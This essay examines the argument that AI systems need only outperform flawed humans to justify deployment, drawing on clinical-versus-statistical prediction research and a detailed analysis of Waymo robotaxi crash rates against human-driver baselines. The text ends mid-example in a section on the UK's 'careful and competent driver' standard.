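# Comparing AI with flawed human baselines to justify deployment

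## The argument that AI need only beat flawed humans

People who want to put an AI system to work often defend it by comparing it with the people who do the job now. Judges are inconsistent, recruiters have prejudices, doctors get tired and drivers look at their phones. An AI system makes mistakes too, but if it makes fewer of them, the defence runs, that is good enough. Lawyers, economists, psychologists and technology companies have used this reasoning to support algorithms in courts, hiring, medicine and on the road. (An algorithm here is a step-by-step rule, today usually a computer program, that turns facts about a case into a prediction or a decision.)

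Two legal scholars who reject the reasoning gave it a name. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call it the Awful Human Argument: people decide badly, machines can decide better, so machines should decide. It is still in circulation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes up the claim that AI is biased but less biased than people when it discusses the option of doing without AI. Defenders would hardly choose Solove and Matsumi's label, but they could accept this version of the reasoning:

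1. People now make a certain kind of decision, and some of their decisions are wrong in ways that do harm.
2. An AI system would make those decisions with less harm overall.
3. Using the AI system would not sacrifice anything that matters more than the harm it avoids, such as a person's chance to appeal.
4. If one available way of deciding does less harm than another, and sacrifices nothing more important, the people in charge ought to use it.
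5. Therefore the people in charge ought to use the AI system.

In this form the conclusion follows. In practice, though, speakers tend to argue mainly for the first premise, with evidence about prejudiced judges and exhausted doctors, and then go straight to the conclusion. Evidence of human failings doesn't show how well a particular machine decides.

### The missing premises

In *Observation of Bias*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Robin Hill presents the argument as a syllogism: AI systems show bias; people show bias; therefore we should use AI systems. Hill grants both premises but points out that the conclusion does not follow from them. It might follow if either of two assumptions were added: that AI systems reach fewer biased conclusions than people do, or that developers can rid AI systems of bias by working on them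 for a while. Hill thinks either could be true but finds neither well supported.

If an AI system already reaches fewer biased conclusions than people do, that is a reason to use it now. The possibility that developers could remove its bias with more work is a reason to do that work, but the case for using the system depends on the result.

Hill then uses the same two premises to conclude "therefore we should use people", and admits that this argument is just as bad. Hill actually relies on two other premises, that AI systems do not recognise their own bias and that people sometimes do. "People" here includes the clerk who reviews paperwork, the institution that investigates its own practices, and a whole society that came to see the unfairness of its rules only after a long struggle over civil rights. But this breadth weakens the case for human deciders, because an institution or an outside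 critic can examine an AI system's decisions as well as a clerk's, provided somebody keeps the records and looks at them.

### Two arguments and an objection

Solove and Matsumi find the Awful Human Argument in the work of several legal scholars. They quote Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor, who wrote that machine learning yields predictions that "often outperform humans in executing important tasks". They also quote Cass Sunstein, whose main concern is "noise", the unwanted variation when two officials, or one official on two days, treat like cases differently. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise and can counteract cognitive biases, since they take no mental shortcuts. He concedes that they can encode discrimination, either through their inputs or because discrimination has shaped the outcome they predict.

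Solove and Matsumi also describe what they call the Better Together Argument, that people and machines together decide better than people alone. They cite Orly Lobel, who holds that AI can help remove bias and detect discrimination early. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The defendant objected that COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, drew on statistics about other people. The court replied that the program merely gave the sentencing judge "more complete information". Solove and Matsumi doubt that the extra information reliably helps, because people often defer to a machine's output when they should question it.

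Their main objection is that human and machine decisions differ in kind, not only in error rate. Comparing them, they write, is comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". Machines work best with quantified information, so decisions that rely on them tend to favour whatever was easy to count. A college would get the most consistent admissions decisions from test scores and grades, but it also wants a balanced class and the occasional exception for an unusual applicant. Criminal sentencing is harder still. An algorithm may estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but it cannot determine how much that estimate should count towards the sentence, and the sentence itself will change the chance of reoffending. Unlike the question of whether someone committed a crime, which has a correct answer, the proper length of a prison term depends on one's theory of punishment.

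Much of the comparison survives these objections where people agree on what a good outcome is. A clerk and a calculator add in very different ways, but anyone can count which gets more sums wrong. Solove and Matsumi say that landing a plane calls for high accuracy, and they generally exclude self-driving cars from their argument, which concerns decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals. The point about numbers is also somewhat weaker since 2024, because language models can read a reference letter or an interview transcript. The point about values still holds. If people disagree about the purpose of a criminal sentence, they won't agree on what counts as an error, so the claim that a machine makes fewer errors is neither true nor false until someone picks a theory of punishment.

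### The defenders' best case

Defenders of this argument are right that imperfection alone is no reason to reject AI. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, observe that government already runs on algorithms of a sort, in officials' heads and in administrative procedure. Individual officials forget, tire and hold prejudices, and groups of officials fall into groupthink. Coglianese and Lai therefore ask which kind of algorithm will work better. They want public officials to decide case by case, according to whether a system would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo".

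It follows that rejecting a better system because it is imperfect does harm. Suppose a clinic's present method misses 20 serious illnesses in every 1,000 patients and a new system would miss 10. If the clinic waits for a system that misses none, ten more people in every 1,000 will go undiagnosed in the meantime than if it had adopted the new one. Sunstein said in an interview that if lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, the moral case for it "starts to look really strong". Similarly, an institution that keeps a more biased process because its replacement still has some bias is choosing the greater injustice.

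Defenders add that people can inspect and repair a program in ways they cannot repair a judge. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht recalls a study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American health care algorithm that used past medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had lower costs because they faced barriers to getting care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The researchers found the flaw, reformulated the algorithm and effectively eliminated the bias. This is a real advantage, since an auditor can run a program twice on the same file, changing only the applicant's race, whereas a loan officer would remember the first reading. But the advantage depends on how much auditing people actually do, and in Inzlicht's example the repair came after researchers had gone looking for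 problems.

David Moschella illustrates this argument with a joke in *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, a commentary for the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Two campers see a bear, and one puts on her running shoes. She can't outrun the bear, but she only has to outrun her friend. AI likewise only has to beat the available alternatives, and Moschella thinks it usually can. But the joke has only two campers, and when AI has several alternatives, it matters a good deal which of them it has to beat.

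### Meehl and the formulas

The best evidence for the general claim is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, while in the statistical method, a clerk puts them into a formula or looks them up in a table. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl had available.

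Some of the winning formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess forecast how 3,000 Illinois parolees would behave by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' grades using an interview and a thick file of tests. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

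By 1996, Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts' forecasts about health and behaviour with those of formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. ("Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.) If the comparison favoured either side, it favoured the experts, who had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a fuller analysis, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of studies and experts in 6–16%.

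A crude formula can outperform experts largely because people do not apply their own judgement consistently. Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians' readings of personality tests and fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the clinician it was based on. Each contained only that clinician's weighting of the evidence, applied the same way each time, so the result clearly illustrates Sunstein's point about noise.

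The most interesting objection is that an expert may know a rare fact that the formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but someone learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Grove and Meehl agree that a person should then overrule the formula, but they deny that experts' ordinary hunches are like knowing about the broken leg. Experts and formulas score the same on cases where they agree, so if experts were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and they are not. Grove and Meehl allow that there might be a few good overrides among the many disagreements that come from experts' inconsistency, but they knew of no study that had separated the two.

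They conclude that it is "unethical" to use the less efficient of two prediction methods in matters like parole. That conclusion is hard to resist when the task is prediction. To the worry that numbers lose nuance, they reply that people can encode anything they can write down, and that experiments can test whether the lost nuance would have improved the forecast. But the studies compare forecasts with outcomes, so they don't show how much a forecast of reoffending should count in sentencing. The studies also don't favour AI in particular. Inzlicht's own example is an admissions committee that scores each applicant out of ten on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the result with pencil and paper. If a rule like that already beats intuition, an AI system that beats intuition may still be no better than the rule.

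### Which humans

So the comparison needs a human baseline, the measured performance of particular people under particular conditions, and there are several to choose from. For a bank that wants an AI system to decide on loans, they would be:

- the average person, someone with no training who reads the application;
- the average practitioner, a typical loan officer on a typical day;
- the specialist, the bank's best underwriter with time to think;
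- the status quo process, which is the officer together with the credit score, the supervisor's second look and the complaints procedure;
- the best achievable alternative without AI, perhaps the same officers with a good checklist, or a simple points formula.

Moschella's target is "the average human", which is the easiest baseline to reach in most skilled work. A system can beat it and still lose to all the others. The average human is a suitable baseline for some purposes. To compare AI with people in general mental abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. It also warns that such tests are no substitute for testing a system in the work it will actually do. For a decision about deployment, the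 status quo process is usually the fairer baseline, because it is what the AI system would replace. A specialist is the wrong baseline where the people concerned would never have seen one.

Comparisons between AI and humans can easily leave out the best achievable alternative. Grove and Meehl complain of a double standard among clinicians, who assume that training could improve the expert but that the formula will stay as it is. Defenders of AI can make the reverse mistake by crediting a system with corrections its developers have not yet made while assuming the human process cannot improve. Recent reporting standards at least make the choice of human baseline visible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks anyone who reports human performance as a reference to state "which humans, under which conditions", and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological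 abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

### Counting the harm

Even with the right baseline, an error rate is only part of what matters. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) reports that Sunstein would judge government algorithms by ordinary benefit-cost tests. On the cost side, the simplest version is:

expected harm = decisions × error rate × average cost per error

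Each term can change the conclusion drawn from the others. An AI system that makes half as many errors as people on the same cases still does more harm if its errors are, on average, more than twice as harmful. This could easily happen in asylum decisions if the AI system mostly erred by sending people back to persecution and officials mostly erred by admitting people with weak claims.

The number of decisions also matters, since AI is cheap to run and institutions that adopt it tend to make more decisions. Suppose officials decide 1,000 cases and get 10% wrong, making 100 errors. If an AI system gets only 5% wrong but the institution uses it to decide 10,000 cases, it makes 500 errors, five times as many despite halving the error rate. Solove and Matsumi quote Stijn Broecke of the OECD, who fears that the "volume and velocity" of AI decisions in hiring could multiply bias. The errors are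 also not necessarily independent, since a single system may repeatedly make the same mistake about the same people.

Whether the 500 errors are worse than the 100 depends on what would have happened to the extra 9,000 cases without the AI. If officials would eventually have decided them, they would have made 1,000 errors on the full 10,000, so the AI system halves the number of errors and also saves time. Inzlicht points to Canada, where more than 260,000 people sought asylum in 2023 and a decision took about four years. Someone has to decide those claims, and the wait itself does harm.

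Perhaps nobody would have made these decisions without AI, and nobody would have been worse off. If an employer starts scoring its whole staff for signs of disloyalty because software has made this cheap, it creates 9,000 unnecessary decisions, and the 450 errors among them are all new harm.

Many real situations fall in between, because some of the 9,000 would have come to harm through neglect without a decision. If each such harm is as bad as an error, the two arrangements do equal harm when 400 of the 9,000, or about 4.4%, would have suffered it. The larger AI programme does less total harm only if the share is higher. The institution could also use the AI system on only the original 1,000 cases, an option this comparison leaves out, with 50 errors in place of 100. The lower error rate supports that use without any guess about the other 9,000. To justify the expansion, its defenders need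 evidence about what happens to people whose cases nobody decides. They also need to check that the 5% error rate holds for the new cases, which may be harder than those on which it was measured. That risk is why Grove and Meehl excluded every study in which the expert and the formula had judged different people.

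## Waymo robotaxis compared with human drivers

Driving is unusually well suited to comparing people with machines, because hardly anyone disputes that a crash is a bad outcome, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure, the amount of activity over which errors are counted. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its public service began in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Its cars have Level 4 automation, which means they do all the driving without human supervision, but only in certain places and conditions.

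The best outside assessment comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. In 2020, the IIHS had estimated in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* that better perception and freedom from incapacitation would by themselves prevent only about a third of crashes, and that avoiding the rest would depend on how companies programmed the cars.

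### Why raw crash counts mislead

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. One report concerns a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

A human driver who had a minor crash would probably tell no one. Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures somebody or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes, sometimes to avoid a higher insurance premium. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported.

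Repair costs and towing are also unreliable measures for comparing the severity of robotaxi and human crashes. Robotaxis carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a gentle bump can do costly damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all the companies and found 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which only the other party's vehicle did. Yet the automated vehicle was usually stationary when the other vehicle hit it. Companies send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

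These differences are large enough to reverse the result. IIHS analysed 372 reports involving Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. The human rate in police records is 4.06 per million miles. Comparing the two rates directly would suggest that Waymo crashes 83% more often than people do.

Human and robotaxi crash rates also need to use the same unit. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars has, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower number would make human drivers look much safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues avoid this by counting each driver's involvement in a crash.

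### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

Teoh and colleagues took all the federal crash reports filed for July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only the kinds of crashes that people report to the police, to make the data for Waymo and human drivers comparable.

1. The files held 1,692 records, but many were updates or duplicates. The robotaxi company Cruise and its owner General Motors, for instance, both reported each Cruise incident. Removing the repeats left 977 incidents.
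2. The researchers dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. Two more had no usable description. That left 736.
3. They read the description of each of the 736 and judged 80 reportable to the police, 79 perhaps reportable and 577 not. The first two groups together make 159 crashes, or 22%.
4. Of the 159, Waymo accounted for 89, Cruise for 50, Zoox for 10 and other companies for 10. Only Waymo published the mileage that a crash rate requires.
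5. In 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes the car was not operating driverlessly. The other 64 were driverless.

The comparison depends most on the third step, in which the researchers judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each incident if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. An airbag deployment always made a crash reportable. A crash usually did not count as reportable because someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases without such agreement.

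This question deals with both reporting problems because it excludes minor crashes below the legal reporting threshold and crashes that drivers should report but commonly don't. But answering it requires judgement, often based on a few vague sentences. The researchers counted every "perhaps" as a "yes", which made the comparison less favourable to Waymo. Of the 64 driverless crashes, 39 were "perhaps" cases.

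The human baseline uses police records from Arizona, California and Texas, covering the same urban areas and years as the Waymo data. It excludes interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. Human drivers had about 901,500 crash involvements over 222 billion miles.

### What 64 crashes can show

The comparison itself is now short:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

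Human drivers: 901,500 crashes ÷ 222,000 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.32, or 68% fewer

Crashes are partly luck, so the same fleet on the same roads would not have exactly 64 every time. For rare, independent events, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, here 8. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that in each direction, from 48 to 80 crashes. A more exact calculation gives 49 to 82 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues report nearly the same range, 60% to 75%.

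The human count, from 222 billion miles, is so large that chance hardly affects it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 64 in Waymo's 50 million miles, so a noticeably more precise estimate would require more Waymo miles.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the researchers could also have misjudged which crashes were reportable. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Misjudgment would erase the difference only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139, or 45%, of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they judged too minor.

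Two checks suggest a smaller error. Across all companies, the federal data record police involvement in 16% of the incidents judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes involved the police, which would still put Waymo 59% below the human rate. Jang used a language model to sort the reports and judged 26.8% of a similar set reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, or 61% below the human rate.

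The companies write these descriptions themselves, so they call for some caution. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The language model identified only 7 of them from the descriptions, and Jang thinks the companies' framing influenced its output. IIHS also depends on Waymo for the mileage, but here too the error would have to be very large. Waymo would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles while claiming 50 million.

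### Four cities

The overall figure conceals large differences between cities. These are the results of Teoh and colleagues, with rates per million miles:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
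| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The crash count in Austin is too small to determine whether Waymo drives better or worse than humans there. Waymo had 2 crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. A count of 2 is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

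More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often, while much of the human driving was in Los Angeles. This difference hardly affects the comparison. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives an expected 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The Phoenix data may slightly overstate Waymo's advantage, because Arizona's damage threshold for reporting a crash was $300, compared with $1,000 in the other two states, so its records included more minor crashes by human drivers. Injury crashes don't depend on that threshold, and Waymo had 81% fewer of them in Phoenix than human drivers did.

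In San Francisco, the 95% interval for the difference, based on 25 crashes, runs from about 4% to 58% lower for Waymo, so its advantage there is real but could be small. Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself, while the human figures cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland. If crashes are more common per mile in the dense centre, this comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

IIHS could not adjust for the kind of street either. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Slow streets probably make crashes less severe but may not make them less frequent, since these streets also have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians.

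### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have made the same comparison with a more elaborate baseline. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It counts crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, which people are more likely to report than dents. Waymo had significantly lower rates of both, and of crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% rarer (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

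Waymo has kept the figures up to date on its website. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study, and the service had reached Atlanta. The company reports these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
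| Crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its crash counts come from reports it must file by law, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The choices behind the benchmark for human drivers need the most scrutiny, because Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes is two and a half times the 1.49 that IIHS found.

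Part of the gap comes from an adjustment for underreporting. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such adjustment and shows an 82% reduction.

Most of the remaining difference comes from location. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In Phoenix this has little effect. Without the adjustment for underreporting, Waymo's benchmark there is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as IIHS's. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark without that adjustment is about 4.6, while IIHS's, which covers a wider area, is 1.27. This explains most of the disagreement about San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes but the reduction is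 76% by IIHS's figures.

Waymo's baseline seems better for San Francisco, since someone who takes a robotaxi across the city centre would otherwise have crossed it in another car. But it relies on a model of how risk varies between neighbourhoods, whereas IIHS's cruder baseline is easier to check. Reassuringly, both show a difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

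Pooling several years of driving also combines different software versions, some no longer in use. Jang (2026), in the insurance paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that the human population changes slowly, but every software release can change a robotaxi's risk abruptly. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so pooling probably made the newer software look worse than it was. Pooling could also make a bad release look safer than it was, until it had driven enough miles to affect the total.

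### Newer cars and better drivers

Both sets of studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including those in old cars with worn brakes. Some of Waymo's advantage might therefore come from its newer cars. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo examined this using insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. They counted third-party liability claims, which other people bring when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. These claims don't depend on anyone calling the police, but they leave out most crashes that were the other party's fault.

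Waymo (2024) reported that its robotaxis had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, it reported reductions of 86% and 90%.

Waymo had two injury claims. Its reductions of 92% and 90% imply about 25 claims over the same distance for the average driver and about 20 for the driver of a recent car, a fifth fewer. The newer cars, or the people who drive them, are safer, but Waymo's advantage was so large that the harder baseline barely reduced it. Two claims are few, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, about seven, would be about 64% below the figure for recent cars.

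An even harder baseline would be a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe". They consider both how people actually drive and how well a person could drive to be legitimate baselines. The choice matters in law because the United Kingdom's standard is a careful and competent driver. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no crash rate for such driving. In its collision avoidance research, Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but this tests responses to particular conflicts and doesn't give a crash rate per mile.

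Professional drivers would also be a natural baseline, because a robotaxi most directly replaces a taxi or an Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but by then Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles to the state regulator. Waymo says no public data currently allow a full comparison with ride-hail drivers across different kinds of crash.

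These studies compare Waymo's robotaxis with the whole population of local drivers. That is a fair baseline for asking whether roads get safer when a robotaxi mile replaces an average human mile, but it is less informative for a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home.

### Empty robotaxis

A robotaxi has no one in it while it drives to its next passenger, but a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt in a crash. Robotaxis would therefore have fewer injury crashes even if they drove exactly like people.

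In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those, 81% did only property damage, compared with 55% of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had passengers. Jang measured the effect on a larger set of driverless crashes from several companies. These are the shares of crashes in which somebody was injured:

- human-driven vehicles: 65.6%;
- all driverless vehicles: 28.1%;
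- driverless vehicles with passengers: 43.8%;
- empty driverless vehicles: 13.8%.

The gap between human drivers and all driverless vehicles is 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counts only vehicles with passengers, the gap shrinks to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. This correction is imperfect because trips with passengers may take different routes and happen at different times than empty trips.

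Jang compares how serious crashes are once they happen, not how often they happen, so subtracting 42% from Waymo's safety advantage would be a mistake. The 68% reduction in reportable crashes doesn't depend directly on injuries, though an injury makes a crash more likely to count as reportable.

Empty seats account for some of the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, and the IIHS counts allow a rough correction. Waymo had 21 crashes with a known or possible injury, 75% below the human rate for the same categories. If all 64 crashes had involved such injuries as often as the crashes with passengers did, there would have been about 29, or 66% below the human rate.

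Waymo has a good reply to the objection that an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did. Its injury figures also include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, who can be hurt even when the robotaxi is empty.

Empty cars can also reduce injuries because they have no occupants to hurt, but the miles they drive add traffic. At the IIHS rates, about three Waymo miles produce as many reportable crashes as one human mile. If a passenger replaces a five-mile drive with a robotaxi trip that covers eight miles, including the empty stretch, crashes still fall by about half. If the passenger would otherwise have taken the train, all eight miles add crash risk on the road. Per-mile rates don't distinguish between these cases, and no one, including Waymo, publishes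 mileage split by whether a passenger was aboard.

### Deaths need far more miles

Deaths are the outcome people fear most from cars, but they are the hardest to compare because they are rare. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 184 times as many crash involvements of all kinds as fatal ones, so a fleet would have to drive about 184 times as far to record the same number of fatal crashes as reportable ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that a comparison needs more miles when events are rarer and fewer when the human and robotaxi rates are further apart.

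Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Suppose that a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, with r deaths per mile. Then

chance of no deaths in n miles = e^(−r × n)

If a fleet were at least as deadly as human drivers, it would be unlikely to drive very far without a death, so a long enough record without one lets us reject that supposition. The usual limit is a 5% chance, which is reached when the human death rate per mile multiplied by the number of miles driven is about 3. Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which means the fleet must drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

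Even that would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it was 20% safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, would take about 11 billion miles of driving. No company could drive that far before opening a service, so most evidence about deaths has to come after deployment, and the first decision to deploy has to be based on milder crashes, simulations and tests.

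Waymo's 271.3 million miles are now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. It is also based on a national average that includes freeways. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that average at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014.

The IIHS data provide a more suitable baseline. On ordinary streets in the four cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the study's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three.

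At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, saying that it has too few miles for a significant result, but its category of serious injury or worse includes them and contains about three crashes. If at most one of the three was fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a less than 2% chance of so few fatal crashes. That chance would be about 6% if two were fatal and 15% if all three were. The calculation is rough, since Waymo's later miles include Atlanta and a different mix of streets. Waymo has now driven enough miles to detect a fatal crash rate far below that of human drivers, but not one that is only moderately lower.

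The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, and a car that nearly eliminates those is unlikely to kill people as often as human drivers do. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations on its own software, so they are weaker evidence than miles driven on the road.

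### Companies that publish no mileage

These findings don't apply to other companies' robotaxis. IIHS found 41 reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. We can't judge whether 41 is high without knowing how far the cars had driven, and companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles. IIHS has asked the regulator to require standard mileage reports from all companies.

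Jang's method avoids the need for the missing mileage data by comparing the kinds of crashes each side has. Every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking driver and one struck driver, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1 for people. For driverless vehicles in the more serious crashes, it was 0.12, meaning they seldom ran into someone else. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 0.14, but it was based on very few crashes. This is mildly encouraging about the other companies' cars. But a company whose cars crashed ten times as often could have the same mix of crashes, so this comparison cannot replace a crash rate.

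Tesla's claims for its driver-assistance software need a different kind of caution. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, so its crash record reflects both the software and the driver. The baseline is also easier to beat. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) observes that recent safety disclosures from the industry generally use average human driving, which includes many older cars without modern safety technology. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) adds that national averages and a manufacturer's figures often cover different roads and define crashes differently. An attentive owner of a new Tesla on an easy road would probably crash less often than the national average even with the software off. Measuring the software's contribution would require comparing crash rates with it on and off, for similar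 drivers in the same cars on the same roads.

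## UK law and the careful and competent driver

A government deciding whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads needs to settle which human drivers the cars have to match. In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to draw up a statement of safety principles for this decision. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that the roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

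The phrase echoes the offence of careless driving, which people commit when they drive worse than would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Parliament therefore took its baseline from a rule about how people ought to drive, whereas the studies of Waymo's robotaxis use records of actual driving.

### Careful drivers and average drivers

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average driving. The average includes people who can drive well but don't always take care, as well as drunk and distracted drivers.

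An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 2 crashes per million miles, while drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers cover the other 10% and have 12. Then

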